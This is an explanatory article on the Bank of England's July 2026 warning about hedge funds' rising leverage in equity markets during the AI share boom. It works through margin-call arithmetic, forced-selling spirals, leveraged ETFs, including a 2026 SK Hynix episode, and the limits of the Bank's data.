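# Hedge funds' borrowing to buy shares in the AI boom: the Bank of England's July 2026 warning

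## What the Bank of England warned about in July 2026

On 7 July 2026 the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, warned in its *Financial Stability Report* that investors were using much more borrowed money to buy shares. Dangers it had identified earlier in the prices of risky assets, government debt and lending to weaker companies remained, and some had grown. The change it singled out since its previous report, in December 2025, was a "substantial increase in the use of leverage in equity markets". Equities are shares, and leverage means holding more assets than one's own money would pay for. The Bank pointed above all to hedge funds, which are private investment funds for institutions and wealthy clients that are free to borrow heavily and to bet on falling prices as well as rising ones.

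The Bank's Governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), in *Financial Stability Report Press Conference*, called the rise in equity leverage the most notable change since December. In his closing words, he said increased leverage, "particularly in equity markets", had made the older dangers worse.

### The committee and its report

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) issued the warning. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), the committee's legal basis is the Bank of England Act 1998, as amended by Parliament in 2012 with effect from 1 April 2013. Its main duty is to identify and monitor systemic risks, and to act to remove or reduce them. Subject to that, it supports the government's economic policy. A systemic risk is one that could stop the financial system as a whole from serving households and businesses. The FPC would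 therefore be concerned if a hedge fund's losses fell on a large bank or its selling disrupted the government bond market, but not if the fund only lost its investors' money.

Most of the committee's tools act on banks and mortgage lenders. For instance, it sets the countercyclical capital buffer, a layer of capital that banks build up in ordinary times and may run down in bad ones. In July it left the rate at 2%. Its headline judgements contained no new rule on leverage in shares, but the committee urged market participants to make sure they understood how large and concentrated their own positions were, and how those positions connected with everyone else's.

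The Financial Stability Report (FSR) comes out twice a year, in summer and winter, and sets out the committee's view of these risks. When the FPC meets between reports, it publishes only a written record. In July the committee judged that the risk of a sharp fall in share prices "remains high", but it gave no date or probability. It also pays much attention to what would make such a fall worse once it had begun, including leverage.

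### How a fund comes to hold more shares than it can pay for

If a hedge fund has 100 of its own money and buys shares worth 200, it borrows the other 100 from its prime broker, the bank or bank unit that lends to hedge funds, holds their securities and executes their trades. This loan, secured by the shares, is called a margin loan. The fund's leverage is 200 divided by 100, or 2. A 10% rise in the shares gains the fund 20, a fifth of its own money, and a 10% fall loses it the same amount.

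After such a fall, the shares are worth 180, the debt is still 100, and the fund's own money has shrunk to 80. Its leverage has risen to 2.25 without any new borrowing. If the broker requires the fund's own money to be at least half the value of the shares, the fund needs 90 and is 10 short. The broker then makes a margin call, which is a demand for more cash or collateral. If the fund cannot find the 10 elsewhere, it has to sell shares. A broker can also make a margin call when prices have not moved, by raising this minimum.

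The fund could have taken the same risk without buying shares by using an equity derivative, a contract whose value depends on the price of shares. In one common form, the total return swap, a bank pays the fund any gain on 200 of shares, and the fund pays the bank a fee and any loss. The fund puts up only part of the 200 as collateral, and falling prices bring margin calls just as they do on a loan. The Bank of England calls leverage from borrowed cash "financial" and leverage from derivatives "synthetic", and it based its July warning on a rise in both.

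### What changed between December and July

To help judge how new the July report's warnings were, the table compares its wording with that of two earlier Bank of England documents. These are the *Financial Stability Report* (2025), published on 2 December, and the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), published on 1 April. Hedge funds borrow against gilts, which are UK government bonds, through repo, short-term loans in which the borrower sells a bond and agrees to buy it back.

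| Document | Share prices | Hedge funds' net borrowing against gilts | Leverage in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, December 2025 | "materially stretched", particularly for AI companies | close to £100 billion | absent from the summary; a box on AI discusses it |
| Bank of England, April 2026 | "particularly stretched" for US companies focused on AI | £74 billion | "record prime brokerage balances", in paragraph 17 |
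| Bank of England, July 2026 | up, and on some measures "more stretched" | around £85 billion | "substantial increase", in the first point of the summary |

In December, the leverage that worried the committee was in government bonds. The headline judgements in the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meetings* (2025), from the same day as the December report, name leveraged positions in sovereign debt and no others. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Sees Rising Financial Risks From AI and Lending* (2025) likewise covered the hedge funds under a sub-heading about £100 billion of leveraged bets on gilts.

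The Bank had, however, already considered borrowing against shares. In the box on AI in its December report, it cited Archegos Capital Management, an investment firm that collapsed in March 2021 when it could not meet margin calls on its equity swaps. The collapse showed how such positions can endanger the banks that finance them. Bank staff had searched UK derivatives data for a similar pattern, in which speculative investors build up large positions in key AI shares across several dealers at once. They saw no signs of "dangerous hidden leverage", but cautioned that the data include only trades with at least one UK party. Global figures showed the face value of equity swaps and forwards growing faster in recent years.

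The July warning is consistent with the December finding. In December, staff looked for hidden concentrations in derivatives on a handful of AI companies and found none. In July, the committee described hedge funds' total borrowing against shares in general, which could be large even without such concentrations.

In its April record, the committee noted that hedge funds "continued to maintain" record balances with their prime brokers, so the record high was not new even in March. But the remark appears under the heading of sovereign debt and concerns the risk to gilts. After a sharp fall in shares, funds that hold both might sell their gilts, or banks might lend less to funds. The headline judgements did not mention leverage in shares. Central Banking's *BoE*, a trade-press report on the April record, lists the three main dangers as government debt, private credit and a fall in the price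 of AI shares.

In July the committee added that the balances had grown by around 40% in a year. It also made the subject more prominent, moving it from the seventeenth paragraph of the previous document to the first thing it wanted readers to notice. The committee's language on share prices changed much less. It had been calling them stretched since before December, and in July it acknowledged that good company earnings explained part of the latest rise.

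The December box also shows why the change of rank matters. At that time the Bank took some comfort from the fact that the AI boom had been funded mostly by companies' own cash and money from shareholders. It reasoned that a fall in AI prices would not necessarily do severe damage to the financial system, because bubbles do most harm when leverage amplifies the shock. Seven months later, leverage had increased among both AI companies and the investors buying shares.

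### The risks around it

Leverage in shares added to a long list of existing concerns, including high share prices. The Bank's preferred measure of these is the excess CAPE yield, which is a share's average earnings over past years as a percentage of its price, minus the real yield on a bond. A low figure means that shares are expensive relative to bonds. For the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, it was nearing levels last seen in the dot-com bubble. When the Bank left out the thirty shares most closely tied to AI, the figure was still around its lowest since 2007, so high prices were not confined to AI.

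The Bank was also worried about government debt. Governments were issuing bonds at a historically high rate, and more of them had short maturities and so needed frequent refinancing. A small number of hedge funds were running similar leveraged trades in several countries' bonds at once. In private credit, where funds rather than banks lend to companies, investors had been asking for their money back, and some funds had limited withdrawals. The mortgage lender Market Financial Solutions had defaulted in February, after two US companies, the car-parts maker First Brands and the car-loan company Tricolor, failed the previous autumn.

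The conflict in the Middle East was behind these. It closed the Strait of Hormuz from late February and kept oil at about $100 a barrel for several months, compared with an average of around $68 over the previous decade. An agreement between the United States and Iran in June brought energy prices most of the way back down, but interest rates stayed higher than before the conflict.

The committee was "particularly concerned" that several of these weaknesses could give way at the same time, and it judged this more likely than in December. It had raised a similar concern in April, soon after the energy shock. The reasoning is that the weaknesses have some causes and investors in common. Higher interest rates push down the price of government bonds, squeeze companies that have borrowed from private credit funds, and can make high share prices harder to justify. Many hedge funds also trade both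 shares and gilts, so losses in one market can lead them to sell in the other. This happened in a mild form within the bond market in the spring, when hedge funds unwound positions that many of them held and their selling amplified the moves in gilt yields, though the market kept working.

### Shares of all kinds, and AI shares

The Bank of England used different evidence for hedge funds' borrowing than for its link with AI. Its headline borrowing figures cover shares of every kind, not just those of AI companies. For the link with AI, it relied mainly on market intelligence, its term for what staff gather from people in the markets. This intelligence suggested that hedge funds had become more concentrated in sectors such as semiconductors.

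In the record of its June meeting, the Bank of England noted the risk that increasing leverage, together with the heavy weight of AI companies in the indices and the number of investors following the trend, would amplify any fall in those companies' shares. The risk from leverage would exist even if hedge funds had spread their borrowed money evenly across the market, because a fund under pressure may sell whatever it owns.

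Lawyers who summarised the report for clients treated the rise in equity leverage separately from AI-related risks. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026) grouped the rise in leverage with government debt and private credit. A&O Shearman's *BoE's Financial Policy Committee publishes July 2026 financial stability report* (2026) listed it under markets and gave AI-related risks a separate entry.

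Hedge funds' borrowing can also be confused with that of AI companies, which are borrowing on a large scale to build data centres. The five biggest spenders accounted for 3% of outstanding investment-grade corporate debt in US dollars at the end of 2025, but for more than 15% of what companies had issued in 2026 by early May. The Bank of England warned about this debt as well, but the companies owe it to bondholders and banks, and it would exist without hedge funds' margin loans.

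### Why the committee still called UK banks resilient

Alongside the warning, the committee judged that UK banks had enough capital and plenty of liquid assets. The major banks' core capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, was 14.2% of their risk-weighted assets in the first quarter of 2026. The judgement rests mainly on a stress test reported in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025). The test modelled how seven large UK lenders would fare in a deep global recession in which the S&P 500 fell by 57%. Their combined capital ratio fell from 14.5% to 11.0%, well above the 6.2% minimum, and no bank had to raise more capital.

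That is good evidence about banks but weaker evidence about leveraged funds. Bad loans to households and companies did most of the damage in the test. Market shocks took away only 0.8 percentage points, after counting what the banks earned from investment banking. The trading losses did include defaults by some vulnerable counterparties, which is how a failing hedge fund would hurt its prime broker. But the exercise tested whether banks could survive a given fall in prices, not how much further prices might fall if many funds had to sell at once.

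The Bank of England wrote in July that a fall in shares on its own would be unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly. Its staff had modelled a 45% drop in the US market and found that UK banks could withstand it. But the Bank worried that concentration, trend-following and borrowed money might turn an ordinary fall into a much larger one.

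## Theory: how forced selling makes a fall in prices larger

The Bank worries about borrowed money because a fall in share prices can force some funds to sell. Their selling lowers prices further, which forces more funds to sell. Economists broadly agree that this can happen but disagree about how large the effect is. Its size depends a good deal on whether the funds can delay selling.

### One fund and its lender

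Suppose a hedge fund buys $300 million of shares with $100 million of its own money and $200 million borrowed from its prime broker. The broker requires the fund's own money to equal at least 25% of the value of the shares. At first it equals 33%.

If share prices then fall by 15%, the holding is worth $255 million. The fund still owes $200 million, so only $55 million of its own money remains, which is 21.6% of the holding. With $55 million, the fund may hold no more than $220 million of shares, because its own money must make up at least 25% of the holding. It therefore has to sell $35 million of shares and use the proceeds to repay the broker. Alternatively, it could repay $8.75 million of the debt with cash from elsewhere. The sale has to be four times as large as the cash payment because selling shares shrinks the holding without adding to the fund's own money.

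If the fall alarms the broker into raising the minimum from 25% to one third, the fund can hold only $165 million of shares and has to sell $90 million. The higher minimum adds $55 million to the sale for the same 15% fall in prices.

With a 25% minimum, the fund stays within its limit and does not have to sell until prices have fallen by about 11%. After that, it must sell roughly $8 million of shares for each further 1% fall. A fund like this can therefore go through a moderate fall without trading, but have to sell heavily in a slightly larger one.

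### The general rule

Some funds do not wait for the lender and instead keep their leverage at a steady level. Take a fund with own money E and leverage L. It holds shares worth L × E and owes (L − 1) × E. Let r be the return on the shares, so that r is −0.15 after a 15% fall. The shares are now worth L × E × (1 + r). The whole gain or loss belongs to the fund, so its own money becomes E × (1 + L × r). To bring its leverage back to L, the fund needs shares worth L × E × (1 + L × r). The difference between the holding it needs and the holding it has is the amount it must trade:

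E × L × (L − 1) × r

A negative result means the fund sells. The fund above, with $100 million of its own money and leverage of 3, sells $90 million of shares after a 15% fall in prices. It sells the same amount under the stricter margin terms, because a minimum margin of one third requires it to return to its original leverage.

The sale grows faster than leverage does. L × (L − 1) is zero for an investor who has borrowed nothing, 2 for a fund with leverage of 2, 6 at leverage of 3 and 12 at leverage of 4.

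The rule applies to rising prices too. After a 15% rise, the same fund would have $145 million of its own money and would need to buy another $90 million of shares to keep its leverage at 3. Its debt would rise 45%, from $200 million to $290 million. Rising prices may therefore cause some of the growth in hedge funds' borrowing during a boom, even if the funds' leverage stays the same.

### From one fund to the market

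One fund's sale of $90 million would hardly move the price of a large company's shares, but many funds may have to sell at once. Let λ (lambda) be the price impact, meaning the percentage by which each dollar of selling lowers prices. Let r₀ be the fall that some piece of news causes before any fund reacts, and let E now be the own money of all the funds together. With falls written as positive numbers, the total fall r is the effect of the news plus the effect of the selling, and the selling depends on the total fall:

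r = r₀ + λ × E × L × (L − 1) × r

Solving for r gives:

r = r₀ / (1 − λ × E × L × (L − 1))

Cheng and Madhavan (2009), in *The Dynamics of Leveraged and Inverse Exchange-Traded Funds*, derived the trading rule and a similar amplification formula for funds that promise the public leveraged returns. The same algebra applies to any group of investors who keep their leverage constant.

Suppose, for illustration, that the funds have $100 billion of their own money and every $1 billion of selling lowers prices by 0.05%. At leverage of 3, a 10% fall in prices forces the funds to sell $60 billion of shares, which lowers prices by another 3 percentage points. That forces another $18 billion of sales, which lower prices by a further 0.9 points, and so on in shrinking steps. The table shows the end result at three levels of leverage.

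| Leverage | A 10% fall becomes | Shares the funds sell | What is left of their $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | $22 billion | $78 billion |
| 3 | 14.3% | $86 billion | $57 billion |
| 4 | 25.0% | $300 billion | nothing |

At leverage of 4, the 10% fall alone would have cost the funds $40 billion, and the rest of their loss comes from their own selling. At leverage of 5, the steps stop shrinking and the formula has no answer, which is why Cheng and Madhavan required the product in the denominator to be less than one. In reality, bargain hunters would start buying, or the funds would fail and their lenders would take over the shares.

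The formula is crude because it assumes that all the sales happen at the final price and that every fund reacts immediately and by the same rule. The price impact is also very hard to know in advance, and it would probably change in a panic.

### The loss spiral and the margin spiral

Brunnermeier and Pedersen, in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2008), built a fuller model in which the lenders' behaviour and the price impact depend on market conditions. Investors who need to sell today often arrive before the investors who would like to buy. Speculators, such as hedge funds and securities dealers, bridge the gap by buying now and reselling later. For each position they must put up a margin, the part of the price they cannot borrow. When speculators run short of money, the market loses some of its usual buyers and gains some sellers.

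In the loss spiral, a fall in prices reduces the capital of speculators who already own shares, so they sell some, and prices fall again. The $35 million sale in the example above is part of such a spiral.

In the margin spiral, lenders respond to a sharp fall in prices by asking for more margin. They often cannot tell whether the shares have become less valuable or buyers are only temporarily absent, and they expect more large moves because large moves tend to follow one another. Speculators then have to cut their positions further, which makes prices swing more and seems to confirm the lenders' fears. In the example, the higher margin requirements cause the extra $55 million of sales.

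In a simplified version of Brunnermeier and Pedersen's numerical example, the lender sets the margin on each share at 2.326 × (10 + 0.3 × the size of the latest price change). The 2.326 is the number of standard deviations that should cover the loss 99 times out of 100. The margin is about 23 if the price has not moved and about 44 if it has just dropped from 130 to 100. After that drop, a speculator with the same amount of money can hold only about half as many shares, even before counting any losses.

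The two spirals also strengthen each other. Brunnermeier and Pedersen calculated how far the price falls for each dollar that speculators lose. The answer is one divided by a number that starts as the margin per share times the extra shares other investors will take for each dollar off the price. Each spiral subtracts something from that number. If it starts at 10, a lost dollar lowers the price by 10 cents. Suppose that either spiral alone subtracts 3. The price then falls by about 14 cents. With both at work the number is 4, and the price falls by 25 cents, so the spirals together add 15 cents where each alone would have added about 4. (The 10 and the 3s are invented to show the arithmetic.)

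The model also allows for sudden falls in price. In one example, a share's true value is 120, and the market can settle either at that price or at about 94. After speculators lose 150 of their 900 in capital, the market can no longer settle at 120, only at a low price. When losses are close to the level at which this happens, a small extra loss can therefore cause a very large fall. If the model is right, calm trading is poor evidence that a market can carry its leverage safely.

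Speculators who are low on money also cut back on everything they trade, most of all volatile assets that require a lot of margin. Losses on AI shares can therefore reduce buying of shares in companies outside the boom, and vice versa.

Some evidence suggests that lenders behave as the margin spiral requires. Brunnermeier and Pedersen, citing an official inquiry, report that during the crash of October 1987 one bank raised its margin from 25% to 30% for all the specialist firms that maintained trading on the New York Stock Exchange.

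### Why no fund has a reason to hold back

Each fund has little reason to sell less, because it bears only a small part of the losses its selling causes. Suppose that the $100 billion in the earlier example belongs to a hundred equal funds with leverage of 3. After a 10% fall, each fund has to sell $600 million of shares in the first round, which lowers prices by 0.03%. That costs the fund about $0.9 million on its own $3 billion holding, and costs the hundred funds together about $90 million. A fund that waited would still lose nearly as much, because the others would sell, and it would then get a worse price for its own shares.

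Economists call this a fire-sale externality. A fire sale is a sale below an asset's worth by someone who cannot wait, and an externality is a cost that falls on people other than the one who causes it. Part of the sellers' loss is a gain for the buyers. The harm to the economy comes mainly from the lower price pushing other borrowers closer to their own limits. A fund has little reason to count that harm when it decides, in good times, how much to borrow. Total borrowing can therefore be too large even if every fund manages its own risk competently, which is the usual argument for having a public authority monitor it.

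A fund may also sell long before its broker requires it to. Many funds set stop-loss limits, which are rules for cutting positions after a certain loss. Suppose the fund with $300 million of shares has a rule to halve its positions once it has lost 10% of its own money. With leverage of 3, a 3.3% fall in share prices causes that loss. The fund still has $90 million of its own money against $290 million of shares, or 31%, which is above the broker's minimum of 25%. But it sells $145 million of shares, about four times what the broker would have required after a 15% fall.

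Other funds limit their estimated risk, which they calculate from how much prices have moved recently. If that estimate doubles, a fund has to halve its positions even if it has not lost any money. These rules protect the fund's investors, and Brunnermeier and Pedersen found that keeping a safety buffer is the best policy for a speculator who fears running out of funding. But the rules also make funds sell sooner. The Bank of England cannot see these limits in data on margin loans, so it has asked fund managers how large a loss they would tolerate before reducing leverage, and it uses their answers in its simulations.

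Forced selling is more dangerous when many funds hold the same shares, because their sales are concentrated in a small part of the market, where each dollar of selling moves prices further. In the earlier illustration, doubling the price impact to 0.1% per $1 billion would turn a 10% fall into one of 25% at leverage of 3, up from 14.3%. Selling can also start without any bad news about the companies, perhaps because one fund's investors want their money back. The other holders of those shares then lose money and may reach their stop-loss limits. The investors best placed to recognise a bargain may be the same funds that are under pressure to sell. The size of these risks therefore depends heavily on whether the Bank's market intelligence about a concentration in semiconductors is right.

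### Leveraged ETFs follow the rule every day

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is a fund whose shares trade on a stock exchange. Most ETFs follow an index. A leveraged ETF is designed to deliver a multiple, usually two or three times, of the daily return on an index or a single share. To do this again the next day, it has to restore its leverage at every close, so it trades by the rule E × L × (L − 1) × r, where E is the fund's net assets, the money that belongs to its investors.

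In an example from Cheng and Madhavan, a fund that promises twice an index's daily return starts the day with $100 of net assets and $200 of exposure to the index. If the index falls 10%, the fund has $80 of net assets and $180 of exposure. It needs $160 of exposure for the next day, so it has to cut $20.

A hedge fund can look for cash or negotiate with its broker, but the manager of a leveraged ETF has almost no choice about how much to trade or when. Anyone who knows the fund's size can work out its order before the close. The fund also buys after every rise, which makes it grow quickly in a long run of good days, even without new investors. If a share rises 10% on two days in a row, it gains 21%, and a fund that promises double its daily return gains 44% before costs.

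Inverse ETFs, which promise the opposite of the market's daily return, also sell into a falling market. When the index falls, an inverse fund makes money, so it has more net assets and needs a larger bet against the index. For a fund that promises minus two times the daily return, L × (L − 1) is 6, the same as for a fund that promises three times.

Many of these ETFs get their exposure through swaps with banks instead of owning the shares. The bank normally holds the shares as a hedge and sells some when the fund reduces its swap, so using swaps usually doesn't change how many shares are sold. A bank with opposite positions for other clients can sell less.

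According to the Bank of England, leveraged equity ETFs in the United States hold around $200 billion, a little over 1% of the roughly $15 trillion in unleveraged ones. They have grown quickly in recent months, especially those holding AI-related shares, and market intelligence suggests that most of their holders are retail investors. The Bank thought this resembled the period before the sell-off of summer 2024.

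The $200 billion could be the funds' net assets or the larger exposure they have built on those assets, and what it implies for a fall depends on which is meant. The Bank called it "holdings", just after writing about assets under management. The table applies the rule to a 5% fall under both readings, first as if every fund promised double returns and then as if every fund promised triple returns.

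| $200 billion read as | Sale if L = 2 | Sale if L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Net assets | $20 billion | $60 billion |
| Exposure | $10 billion | $20 billion |

Net assets is the more natural reading of the figure, since it appears beside one for ordinary ETFs. Murray and Sammon (2026), in *Measuring Longer-Horizon Leveraged ETF Performance*, put the assets under management of leveraged ETFs at over $100 billion, but this does not settle which reading is correct. The funds use different leverage multiples, so the true amount would lie somewhere between the columns. All these sums leave out money that investors put into the funds or take out on the day.

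### Whether investors offset the funds' trading

New money from investors can remove a leveraged ETF's need to sell after a fall. In Cheng and Madhavan's example, the fund had $80 of net assets and $180 of exposure after the fall. If investors saw a chance to buy cheaply and added $10, net assets would rise to $90. The fund would then need the $180 of exposure it already had, so it would not have to sell. If investors took out $10 instead, it would have to sell $40.

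Ivanov and Lenkey (2018), in *Do leveraged ETFs really amplify late-day returns and volatility?*, studied US equity ETFs from 2006 to 2014 and found that these flows substantially reduced the funds' need to trade, even in periods of severe stress. Lenkey (2024) reviewed the wider literature in *The market impact of leveraged ETFs* and concluded that the effect on prices was statistically significant but too small to matter. In his study with Ivanov, the effect was less than one basis point (0.01 percentage points) of the average late-day return. The studies that found a large effect all used data from 2011 or earlier, and in his view most used seriously flawed methods.

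Lenkey could also point to a failed prediction. Tuzun (2013), in *Are Leveraged and Inverse ETFs the New Portfolio Insurers?*, compared the funds' trading with portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling automatically as prices fell that contributed to the crash of 1987. Tuzun warned that the funds, which then had about $20 billion, could destabilise financial and small-company shares if they doubled in size. By 2023 they had more than $80 billion worldwide, and Lenkey saw no sign of the damage. His survey relies partly on his own earlier study, but the funds' growth without obvious trouble is a fair point in its favour.

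Events in South Korea in 2026 suggest that the sceptical view does not hold everywhere. In May the Korean exchange listed sixteen leveraged ETFs on two companies, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, both of which make memory chips for AI. On 5 June, SK Hynix's share price fell by 9.9%. Zhao (2026), in *Preying on Leveraged ETFs*, calculated that the trading rule required leveraged products tied to the stock around the world, which had net assets of 21.5 trillion won, to sell 4.3 trillion won of it. That was 36% of a day's trading, and most of it had to be sold around the close, when only about a tenth of the day's trading normally takes place.

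Zhao measured what he calls the loop gain, the number subtracted from one in the amplification formula. It is the trade that leveraged ETFs must make for a given price move, multiplied by the price impact at the close. For all but one of the US companies with leveraged ETFs in his sample, it was between 0.03 and 0.10. By the simple formula, a 10% move would become one of 10.3% to 11.1%. For SK Hynix the loop gain averaged 0.51, enough to double a move. His full model also allows for traders who bet against the price move, and for price impact that tails off as orders get larger. Using that model, he estimated that the ETFs' trading had raised SK Hynix's annualised volatility from 100% to about 137% over nine weeks.

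Part of this came from speculators who anticipated the funds' orders. If chip shares fell overnight in the United States, they could sell SK Hynix as soon as the Korean market opened and buy it back at the close, when the leveraged funds had to sell. Their early sales lowered the price, which made the funds' orders larger. Lenkey had found no evidence in the older literature, which dealt mainly with the United States, that such strategies were profitable. Zhao argues that both findings can be right, because the strategy is profitable only when the funds are large compared with the market they trade in.

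The two sides disagree more directly about investor flows. Zhao found no significant correlation between money entering or leaving the funds and their returns on the same day, so investors cannot be relied on to offset the funds' sales. AMRO, a regional body that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, described the evidence as mixed. It noted that investors in leveraged ETFs often buy after a fall, but concluded from recent experience that a fund based on a single share can still add to volatility.

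The evidence so far gives little reason for alarm about US index funds. Their trades are spread over many large companies, and Zhao's own measurements are consistent with the sceptics' view. There is more reason for concern about funds tied to one company or a narrow group of companies, where the Bank saw much of the recent growth.

Much of the price effect reverses quickly. In Korea, about three quarters of the first day's response to US news had disappeared by the next close. The reversal limits the harm to patient investors but helps a hedge fund with a margin loan less, because its broker may make a margin call while the price is temporarily low. The fund then misses the recovery on any shares it sells to meet the call.

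### When the spiral fails to start

The simplest way for a fund to avoid forced selling is to hold spare collateral. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, speculators' losses don't affect prices as long as they have money to spare. The fund in the margin example would have needed only $8.75 million of extra cash to avoid selling $35 million of shares after a 15% fall. If most hedge funds keep such reserves, and their own stop-loss rules allow them to use the money, the amplification formula greatly overstates the selling in a moderate fall.

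Some brokers also agree by contract not to change their margin requirements for a certain period. This would have kept the fund's sale at $35 million instead of $90 million, but the fund would still have had to meet the 25% minimum. Hedge funds limit how quickly their investors can withdraw money by requiring notice of a month or more, and sometimes by using a "gate" that caps total withdrawals at any one time. Brunnermeier and Pedersen point out that credit lines from banks are less dependable, because the contract may let the bank withdraw them if conditions worsen.

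Lenders do not always raise margin requirements when prices fall. A lender who is confident that prices have fallen only because of a shortage of buyers may accept a lower margin, since the shares are likely to recover. In a crisis, lenders usually lack the information to be that confident. In 1987 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York urged lenders to relax their margin requirements.

Many hedge funds hedge against a general fall in share prices. They sell borrowed shares that they expect to do badly, planning to buy them back at a lower price, and hold others that they expect to do well. Suppose a fund with $100 million of its own money holds $300 million of shares and has sold $240 million of borrowed shares. If all the shares fall by 15%, the fund loses $45 million on the first group and gains $36 million on the second. Its net loss is only $9 million, although a measure that added both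 sides together would make it look more leveraged than the unhedged fund. Brokers ask for less margin on offsetting positions like these.

The hedge works only if the two groups of shares move together. If the shares the fund holds fall by 15% and the shares it has sold do not move, it loses the full $45 million, as it would with no hedge. This can easily happen when many funds own the same shares. As they reduce their positions, they sell those shares and buy back the ones they had bet against, so they lose on both sides at once, perhaps without much movement in the overall index. A broker who fears this may stop giving credit for the hedge.

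Finally, investors who have not borrowed may be ready to buy. Pension funds, insurers and ordinary investment funds do not face margin calls on shares they have paid for in full, and if they buy readily, the effect on prices stays small. When hedge funds sold gilts in the spring of 2026, for example, asset managers, insurers and pension funds bought them. In the gilt crisis of autumn 2022, pension funds and insurers sold only about half as much before the Bank intervened, yet the market seized up. The Bank attributed the difference largely to the speed of the sales, which took place within a week in 2022 but over a month in 2026.

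## How much hedge funds have borrowed against shares

In July the Bank of England knew that hedge funds' borrowing against shares had reached a record, but it did not publish a total. Supervisory intelligence (what supervisors learn from the firms they oversee) showed that this borrowing had grown by around 40% worldwide in a year. Transaction reports gave amounts in pounds, but only for business covered by UK reporting rules. The Bank of England (2026) cited both sources in its opening remarks at the July press conference as evidence that leverage in shares had increased. Neither source counts the funds' own money, so they can't show whether the funds borrowed more relative to what they had.

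### The record at the prime brokers

The 40% figure refers to hedge funds' "equity prime brokerage balances". The Bank of England did not give an amount in pounds or dollars with the figure. It also did not define the term, which people in the markets use in several ways.

Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money, holds $200 million of shares and has sold $50 million of borrowed shares. Its prime broker could record a balance of $100 million (the cash loan), $200 million (the shares held) or $250 million (all positions, long and short). If the fund borrows another $100 million to buy more shares, the loan doubles, the holding grows by 50% and total positions grow by 40%. A 40% rise in balances could therefore mean that lending rose by 40% or that it doubled, depending on what the balance measures.

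The main advantage of this source is that it covers lending in New York, where much of the world's lending to hedge funds takes place. UK transaction reports would miss that lending. The main drawback is that outsiders cannot check the figure, because they do not know which brokers it covers or exactly when the year began and ended.

### What banks in the UK have reported

The transaction reports are made under two sets of rules, UK EMIR for derivatives and UK SFTR for loans secured on shares and bonds. Bank staff combined them with data that identify which parties are hedge funds, and charted UK banks' business with those funds from January 2022 to early 2026. The table gives approximate figures for US dollar shares and growth rates calculated from them.

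| UK banks' business with hedge funds in dollar shares | January 2022 | Early 2026 | Total growth | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin lending | £110 billion | nearly £200 billion | 80% | 15% |
| Equity derivatives, gross notional | £400 billion | over £1 trillion | 150% | 25% |

Business in other currencies grew more gradually and remained much smaller, and little of it was in sterling shares. The UK banks are therefore exposed mainly to the American stock market.

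Both average growth rates are well below 40%. Growth may have sped up in the last year, or borrowing may have grown faster where the UK rules don't apply. The brokers' balances may also include positions that the loan figures leave out. The chart ends in early 2026, so it doesn't cover the months just before the July warning.

Margin lending counts only the money lent, while gross notional counts the whole position, so the two rows of the table should not be added together or taken to show that derivatives matter five times as much as loans. If a fund puts up £50 million and borrows £50 million to buy shares, it adds £50 million to the first row. If it takes the same £100 million position through a swap, with £50 million as collateral, it adds £100 million to the second row. A fund that switched from loans to swaps would increase the combined total without taking more risk.

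The figures also overstate the funds' net debt, because "gross" margin lending counts lending in both directions between banks and funds. If a bank lends a fund £100 million and the fund lends £30 million back, the gross figure is £130 million, but the fund's net debt is only £70 million.

Gross notional has a similar problem because it counts offsetting trades in full. A fund might receive the return on £100 million of a company's shares from one bank and pay the return on the same shares to another. It would then have £200 million of gross notional but would not gain or lose if the share price moved. The gross figure is still of some use to the lenders, because if the fund fails, each bank is left with its own trade and cannot offset it against the other bank's.

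The derivatives figure covers every type of product, including options, whose notional value can overstate a fund's exposure to shares. An option to buy £100 million of shares has a notional value of £100 million. But if the share price is well below the price above which the option pays out, a 1% rise in the shares may gain the option's owner only as much as owning £20 million of them would.

Other features of the data make the figures too low. The Bank counts the UK subsidiaries of foreign banking groups as "UK banks", but not those groups' offices elsewhere. If a fund managed in Connecticut borrows from the New York arm of an American bank, the loan isn't counted. If the bank moves that loan to its London subsidiary, the UK total rises by the full amount, even though the fund's borrowing hasn't changed.

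The Bank warned that its chart may understate some lending, because banking groups may provide that lending mainly through entities outside the UK rules. The chart may also cover only part of the funds' derivatives, because only parties managed or based in the UK have to report. The Bank also said it had incomplete coverage of funds based abroad and only partial information on hedge funds' risk-taking.

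The figures of £200 billion and £1 trillion are rough guides to the size of the business, because they contain errors in both directions. The upward trend is more reliable, since it appears in both loans and derivatives, and the brokers' balances have also risen. But the sources are not fully independent, because a loan from a London prime broker could appear in both the transaction reports and the global balances.

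By early 2026, UK banks' net lending to hedge funds against government bonds in all currencies was between £200 billion and £270 billion. Their lending against shares was close to the lower end of that range, but that figure is gross rather than net.

### Whether 40% more borrowing means higher leverage

A fund's debt can grow by 40% while its leverage stays the same. A fund with 100 of its own money and 100 of debt can hold 200 of shares, which gives it leverage of 2. If the shares rise by 20%, they are worth 240, and the fund's own money grows to 140. To return to leverage of 2, the fund needs 280 of shares, so it borrows another 40, which raises its debt from 100 to 140.

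If a fund keeps its leverage at L and its shares return r, its own money and its debt both grow by L × r. For debt to grow by 40%, share prices must rise by 20% at leverage of 2, about 13% at leverage of 3, and 10% at leverage of 4.

Share prices did rise by about that much. The S&P 500 gained a little more than 10% between late June and early December 2025, then around 10% between the Bank's December and July reports. A fund that held the index and kept its leverage at 2 would have increased its debt by more than 40% over the year.

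New money from investors can have the same effect, as the table shows. The last column assumes that share prices fall 10% and the fund then sells enough shares to return to the leverage it had just before the fall.

| How the fund gets there | Own money | Debt | Leverage | Shares sold after a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Shares rise 20%, and the fund borrows to restore its leverage | 140 | 140 | 2.0 | 28 |
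| Investors add 40, and the fund borrows another 40 | 140 | 140 | 2.0 | 28 |
| The fund borrows another 40 with no new money of its own | 100 | 140 | 2.4 | 34 |

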